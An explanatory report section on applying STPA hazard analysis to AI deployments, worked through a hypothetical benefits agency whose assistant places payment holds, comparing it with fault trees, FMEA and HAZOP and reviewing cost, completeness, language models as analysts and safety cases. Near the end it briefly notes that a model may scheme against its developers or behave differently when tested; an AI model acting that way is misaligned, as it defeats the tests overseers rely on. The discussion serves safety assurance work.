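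Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports a recommendation to make it a criminal offence for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government also wants to penalise companies that do not report incidents quickly. These measures could conflict, because the threat of prosecution might make a company reluctant to disclose a breach that nobody else has noticed, even though it could be penalised for staying silent. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

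## Evidence, cost and comparison with other methods

An agency about to buy an AI assistant needs to know whether STPA would reveal more hazards in advance than an older method, and how much work it would take. Few studies compare the methods directly, and STPA's developers and supporters carried out the best-known ones. Most of the evidence comes from aircraft, cars and ordinary software, where one organisation usually controls the design.

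### Three older methods at the benefits agency

Fault tree analysis starts with one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with each component and identifies how it could fail and what would happen next. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each flow of material or information.

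An analyst at the benefits agency could draw a fault tree for a claimant who misses her rent because of a wrongful hold. Suppose 5% of qualifying claimants have an incomplete file when the assistant checks it, the assistant places a hold on 80% of those payments, and caseworkers fail to lift half of those holds in time. Then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2% of qualifying claimants miss their rent. STPA does not produce such a figure. But the tree contains only the causes the analyst thought of, and the 2% is only as accurate as the three estimates used to calculate it.

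In FMEA, analysts rate each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to rank the failures. If the ratings run from 1 to 10, a scanner that loses pages might score 8 × 2 × 5 = 80. The mailroom's five-day delay might not appear in the ranking, because a letter scanned on the fifth day meets the target and nobody would list it as a failure.

A HAZOP team would probably do better in this case. Applying the guide word "late" to the flow of documents from the mailroom to the case file leads directly to the missing tenancy agreement, so STPA is not the only method that could have protected the claimant. STPA's advantage is that its control structure includes the mailroom and the caseworkers from the start. A HAZOP team with only the integrator's software diagrams would not see the flow of paper.

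### Comparisons on the same system

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart worked in three teams of seven on the software of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each team used a different method on each system, and together the teams covered all nine pairings of method and system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and did not know the researchers' hypotheses. At the end of each session, the team agreed on one list of software safety requirements.

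| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which usually means the share of a known, complete list. Nobody had a complete list of requirements for these systems, so the researchers divided each method's count by the total from all three methods. The three shares add up to exactly 100%, but they would add up to more if the methods had found some of the same requirements and the researchers had counted each only once in the total. The percentages therefore show each method's share of the combined count and cannot show what proportion of the real dangers the students found.

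STPA also took 23% longer than FMEA and 32% longer than fault trees. Its lead over FMEA falls from 36% to about 10% when measured by the share of requirements reported per hour.

The result comes from nine team lists, three for each method, so one unusually good team could have changed it noticeably. The researchers took their requirement types partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. The students were also beginners, and professionals with years of practice in FMEA might have done much better with it. The students rated the diagrams and tables of the older methods as easier to understand than STPA's.

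Leveson and colleagues had earlier compared STPA with ARP 4761, an aircraft safety assessment process that includes fault trees and FMEA, by applying both to the same wheel brake system. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson designed STPA to cover these areas, so the result supports her reasoning. But she also knew where ARP 4761 was likely to be weak, and a team experienced in using it might have produced a stronger analysis with it.

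Both comparisons came from people with an interest in STPA. Leveson created it, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner built XSTAMPP, a software tool for carrying it out. Nobody without such an interest has confirmed their results in a study of similar design, though the results may still be right. The evidence for preferring STPA to HAZOP is weaker still. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes STPA as a replacement for methods such as HAZOP and calls it "arguably more effective" for complex systems with machine learning, but the word "arguably" shows that this is an opinion.

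A better test would give equally experienced teams the same documents and the same number of hours, then compare each team's list with the incidents that occurred over the next year or two. This would measure what a buyer cares about, and no method's supporters would decide what counted as a finding.

### Google's pilot

The best-known evidence from industry comes from Google. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, first used STPA in 2020, according to conference slides by Klein (2025). Mylius, citing a 2021 Google document by Falzone and Thomas, reports that two engineers spent five months working part-time on a pilot. They found defects in a service and concluded that an analysis done at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

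If each engineer spent half of their time on the pilot, the total was five person-months. That is little work to avoid four major incidents at a company of Google's size. However, the incidents had already happened, so the engineers may have known what kind of defect to look for. Preventing an incident would also have required someone to believe the finding and fix the defect before anything had gone wrong. The figures also don't show whether the same two engineers would have found the defects by another method, or by spending the same time reading the design closely. John Thomas, one of the document's authors, co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

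Google has continued to use the method, which suggests that its engineers find the results worth the time. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss) says that the reliability teams have adopted STAMP, including STPA and CAST. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* (Holthaus) reports increasing success in finding problems before they cause an outage. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, so some of the success may come from the adapted version.

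Google also develops general-purpose AI, but the examples it has published concern its ordinary services. Google's page on STAMP features a CAST analysis of a Google Maps incident involving misnamed cities. For these services, Google writes the software, runs it and owns the logs, so its engineers can ask colleagues how any part of the control structure works, whereas the benefits agency would have to ask two other companies.

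### Trials on AI

The 2024 trials by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon showed that STPA could produce findings about machine learning, but not whether it found more than another method would. Thomas and Young (2026) report in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* that the US Air Force has used STPA before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. An aircraft has a fixed set of controls and a test range around it, so this case is closer to embedded machine learning than to a general-purpose assistant.

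The published work on general-purpose models, by Mylius, by Barrett and colleagues, and by Doshi and colleagues, uses invented or simplified cases. No developer appears to have published an STPA of a general-purpose model in real use.

In September 2025, Mylius wrote that the leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts for identifying risks but described no systematic method. He recommended that a company without such a method assign one or two people to a pilot on a single threat. They would interview staff who know the system, carry out the analysis, and compare the results with the risks the company had already identified. The company would record the hours spent and count the new loss scenarios, weighted by the severity of the losses.

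A developer could run such a pilot privately, and some may have. Published results would help outsiders more if they included the scenarios that turned out to be trivial or mistaken. A list of 50 new scenarios is much less impressive if engineers spent a month rejecting 45 of them than if 40 are worth acting on.

### How much work it takes

Reports of the time STPA takes vary widely because the systems differ so much in size. In *STPA for program management* (2025), two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week to analyse a programme that selects and adapts training material about generative AI. The analysis covered the people who ran the programme and did not include any AI system.

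| What they analysed | Who did the work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Software in one of three small systems | A team of seven students | 116 minutes on average |
| A programme of training material about generative AI | Two facilitators and the programme's owner | About 50 hours in total over four months |
| An AI-flown aircraft before its flight test | US Air Force | One to two weeks |
| A Google service | Two engineers | Five months, part-time |

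In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain how the work multiplies from one step to the next. A small system with 5 components might have 20 control actions. STPA checks each action for four types of unsafe control action, which gives up to 80, and checks each of those for four types of loss scenario, which gives up to 320 scenarios. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each scenario, the last step alone takes up to 80 hours, or two working weeks.

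Raeisdanaei and colleagues' figures show a constant 16 scenarios for each control action, so doubling the number of actions doubles the work. This growth is linear, although they describe it as exponential. However, the number of actions can rise faster than the number of components, because each new component may interact with several existing ones.

According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA takes less time and fewer resources than traditional methods and finds more causes. The Stuttgart students, however, took longest with STPA. The claim and this result could both be true, since a beginner's two-hour exercise on a small system is weak evidence about a large project, where a full FMEA has to cover thousands of parts. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt that STPA is always faster.

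In response to the objection about cost, Mylius argues that analysts can reuse much of their work, and that a company can start with the loss that worries it most and examine only the unsafe control actions that lead to it. He also agrees with Leveson and Thomas that problems are cheaper to fix early in a design.

This last benefit goes mainly to whoever designs the system. By the time the benefits agency sees the assistant, the developer has trained the model and the integrator has connected the hold command. The agency can still change its mailroom and its contract, but it would be paying for an analysis whose cheapest fixes the developer and integrator could have made a year earlier.

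Reuse matters most for general-purpose AI because developers release new models often. A new model does not change who can lift a hold or how long the mailroom takes, so the control structure should stay valid after most updates, though the loss scenarios that depend on the model's behaviour may not. Suppose the agency's analysis contains 320 scenarios, 40 of which depend on how the model reads documents. Rechecking those 40 after an update takes 10 hours at 15 minutes each, if the analysts marked them when they first wrote them. Otherwise, someone has to reread all 320 to find them.

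### The lack of probabilities

STPA identifies ways in which a loss could happen but does not estimate how often each will occur. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed largely for nuclear plants and similar installations, is meant to provide these estimates. Analysts list the sequences of events that lead to harm, estimate the probability and harm of each, multiply the two, and add up the products to get the expected harm.

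Without such numbers, it is hard to decide what to fix first. The agency's loss scenarios include the mailroom's delay and the agreement scanned into the file of a claimant with the same name. If late scanning causes six wrongful holds a month and mixed-up names cause one every two years, late scanning causes 144 times as many. An agency that can make only one fix this year should probably fix the mailroom delay, but it couldn't determine that from the STPA results.

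Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the most suitable basis for assessing the risks of the most advanced AI, because data are scarce and quantitative methods can fail for unprecedented events. This argument is persuasive for catastrophes. If experts' estimates of the yearly chance of major sabotage by an AI system ranged from one in a thousand to one in a million, the expected harm would vary by a factor of 1,000, and a precise-looking total would mostly reflect whose estimate the analyst used.

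The reply is much less persuasive for an ordinary deployment. The benefits agency places hundreds of holds a month and can count the wrongful ones. It can use STPA to find the loss scenarios and then measure how often each occurs, so it need not choose between the two approaches. The main difficulty is that the counts describe the model in use at the time. After an update, six wrongful holds a month may become one or twenty, but the agency can still use the list of scenarios to decide what to count again.

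Leaving out probabilities also has an advantage, because an analyst who must assign every event a probability may drop one that seems unlikely or that she has no data for. At the English chemical reactor, few engineers would have thought a gearbox alarm likely just after the catalyst entered. STPA keeps such a case on the list, so someone can see that an interlock would be cheap.

### Dependence on the analyst

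Two competent teams can produce different control structures for the same system, and every step after the second depends on that structure. Thomas and Young based their advice on quality control on an audit of one government's STPA effort. For projects with serious consequences, they recommend that organisations require certified practitioners, a written implementation plan and formal approval by a lead STPA engineer. They also warn against giving decision-makers a long spreadsheet without highlighting the most important findings. Their advice suggests that following the procedure is not enough to produce good results.

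Mylius replies that STPA is teachable because it is systematic, and estimates that someone who already works in system safety would need a few weeks to learn it. AI companies could hire such people or bring in trainers. A benefits agency may have nobody with that background, and a caseworker who knows how long the post takes may never have drawn a control structure. The agency would probably do best to pair her with an outside facilitator, which adds to the cost.

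Supporters can also point out that the analyst's judgement matters in every method, and that STPA at least leaves a record others can check. But a reviewer can't tell from one team's record how much another team's results would have differed.

### Completeness

STPA cannot guarantee a complete list of the ways a system can have a loss, because an analyst can overlook a context or leave a controller out of the control structure diagram. Even careful work in the later steps may not reveal the omission. Klein therefore overstates what STPA can deliver by telling software engineers that its output is a comprehensive list of "all the ways a system can have a loss".

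Ecologists have a technique for estimating how many animals they have not seen, which software engineers have also used for defects, and an agency could borrow it. Two teams analyse the system separately. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ loss scenarios, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other 30, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten remain.

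The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious scenarios, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the integrator gives both teams the same incomplete description, neither will find the mailroom's delay, and the estimate will not account for it. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is only weak evidence that the analysis is complete. Using two teams also doubles the cost of the analysis.

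### Language models as analysts

Much of STPA consists of asking the same questions about each control action. Language models can do this quickly, and several groups have tried using them to reduce the work, mostly in the last two steps.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to find unsafe control actions in a car's automatic emergency brake and in a system that manages electricity demand. They compared the results with published analyses by human experts. When they asked ChatGPT to carry out an STPA without further guidance, it found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had found. When they led it through the steps one at a time, it found all of the experts' unsafe control actions and more. The results were best when human experts examined each answer before writing the next question, but this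 also took the most time and skill.

Qi and colleagues conclude that this kind of collaboration may outperform human experts alone, but the comparison favored the collaboration. The published analysis of the emergency brake listed only four unsafe control actions for the brake command, and the best arrangement combined ChatGPT with experts who could add their own ideas. Experts who spent the same extra time without ChatGPT might also have found more. ChatGPT's training data may even have included the published analyses.

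The researchers also tested different wordings of the request on 38 control actions. Spelling out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the proportion of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with a plain request. But this wording averaged 1.5 fewer correct answers per control action than a general-purpose template. An analyst who wants few mistakes would therefore choose a different wording from one who wants few omissions.

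Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise other early work in which at most about half of the models' output was correct. In their own system, human engineers define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. GPT-4o then receives an image of the diagram and the earlier results, and writes unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, up to 50 per request in their experiments. An engineer rejects poor entries and adds any that are missing.

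Raeisdanaei and colleagues report high accuracy, but they tested the system on a worked example from the *STPA Handbook*. The handbook is public, so the example may have been in GPT-4o's training data. They also measured how many of the model's suggestions an engineer accepted as valid. A model could score well on this measure even if it produced 50 sensible variations on the same few ideas and missed an important one.

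#### Running STPA on the tool that runs STPA

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* assigns more of the analysis to an ordinary program. The language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The program then creates four slots for each control action, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model has to fill every slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot accidentally skip one.

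The results still varied greatly between models. The researchers gave five models the same instructions and had them analyse an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. When four models analysed the tool itself, the totals were 48, 48, 128 and 248. All are multiples of four, which suggests that the researchers counted all four slots for each control action and that the models listed between 12 and 62 control actions for the same tool. The program can ensure that every slot is filled, but the number of control actions listed still depends on the model.

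The longer list is not necessarily better. As the researchers acknowledge, no human experts analysed the same systems for comparison, so nobody knows whether the 183 cases include important ones missing from the 45 or mostly divide the same cases more finely.

The researchers ran STPA on the tool because an analysis tool can itself cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that does not exist or presenting one model's opinion as settled. They derived their 29 principles from this analysis, then tested whether the tool would arrive at the same ones when it analysed its own design. A pair of strong models covered 18 of the 21 principles for the analysis and all eight for the surrounding machinery. A weaker pair covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

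This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models' instructions already contained all 29 principles and the researchers checked for them by searching the output for matching words. A run with no principles in the instructions provides better evidence. In that run, the weaker pair covered six of the eight machinery principles, more than with the full set, so the models were finding at least some of these problems in the tool's design and not just repeating their instructions. An earlier run had suggested that fuller instructions improved coverage, but the researchers reported that the effect disappeared when they repeated the run with fixed settings.

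The principles did improve the tool's behaviour in another test. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations or excessive confidence, and graded the responses from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 1.03 without principles to 1.85 with the 21 principles for the analysis. A generic instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. An agency that uses a language model for STPA should therefore give it detailed rules for the task.

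#### What remains for people to do

All of the experiments in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* together cost tens of dollars in model fees, so the first draft of an analysis is now very cheap to produce, but the expert time needed to review it is still expensive. If an expert spends five minutes on each unsafe control action, reviewing 45 takes under four hours and reviewing 183 takes more than 15. The review is also harder than these times suggest, because she has to notice what the draft omits as well as find the mistakes in it. One way to reduce this problem is for her to write her own short list before she reads the model's.

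The model's analysis also depends on the description people give it. When the researchers gave the tool a short description of itself that left out one of its parts, the analysis did not cover the corresponding principle. At the benefits agency, the integrator could describe the assistant, the case files and the payment system in detail without mentioning that the mailroom has five days to scan the post. A language model's output might include the question of how documents reach the file, which would be very useful, but somebody would have to find the answer.

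If the agency used the assistant's own model to analyse the assistant, the analysis could miss the same problems the assistant misses. Using a different model reduces this risk, although models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

### From STPA to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. STPA's results already form a chain from losses to causes, and Mylius shows how to turn that chain into an argument. Part of the safety case for the benefits assistant would read as follows.

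1. The assistant is safe enough to place holds at this agency.
2. This is true if the agency prevents each of its listed losses, including an entitled person going without income.
3. The agency prevents that loss if no payment is on hold while the claimant qualifies.
4. No such hold occurs if the assistant never places one on a qualifying claimant's payment and the payment system carries out its orders correctly.
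5. The assistant never places one if the agency has dealt with every loss scenario, including the one in which a document is still in the mailroom.
6. The agency has dealt with that scenario because an ordinary program blocks any hold until the mailroom's five working days are up. Test results and logs show that the program works.

The main practical benefit is that a reviewer can see how the steps of the argument depend on each other. If the mailroom's target changes from five days to eight, the evidence in the last step no longer supports the step above it, and the agency knows which part of the argument to repair. With a safety case written as ordinary prose, somebody would have to remember that the argument depended on the mailroom's target. Mylius also suggests using STPA to check an existing safety case by looking for loss scenarios that the argument doesn't address.

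Several of the steps rest on judgement. The second assumes that the list of losses is complete, and an agency that had left out misleading letters could build a flawless argument without mentioning them. The fifth assumes that the analysts found every loss scenario. With STPA, a reviewer can check that they considered each control action, which is some evidence that they found every scenario but not proof.

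The argument also treats prevention as absolute, although the agency cannot always know whether a claimant qualifies. A more accurate third step would be that wrongful holds are rare and short, with limits such as no more than one in 10,000 payments and none lasting more than two days. STPA cannot supply those limits, so the agency, its lawmakers or its claimants have to decide what they will accept.

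Small doubts about the evidence also add up. Suppose the agency has a safeguard for each of 320 loss scenarios, and each safeguard has a 99.9% chance of working as described. If the safeguards are independent, the chance that all of them work is 0.999^320, or about 73%. One broken safeguard does not necessarily lead to a loss, since others may catch the problem, but a reviewer should be less confident in the top claim than in each piece of evidence.

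For the most capable models, the evidence underlying a safety case may be its weakest part. Mylius cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to make safety cases that justify high confidence, because it is hard to secure the models and to rule out that a model is scheming against its developers. If a model behaves differently when tested, any step that relies on tests becomes less reliable. Mylius answers that STPA's loss scenarios would improve a company's risk assessment even if it released the model without such a safety case.

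A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody uses. Mylius advises keeping the analysis focused on action, drawing on the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan. At the benefits agency, this would mean making a named person responsible for each safeguard in the argument, with the authority to switch off the hold command if that safeguard stops working.
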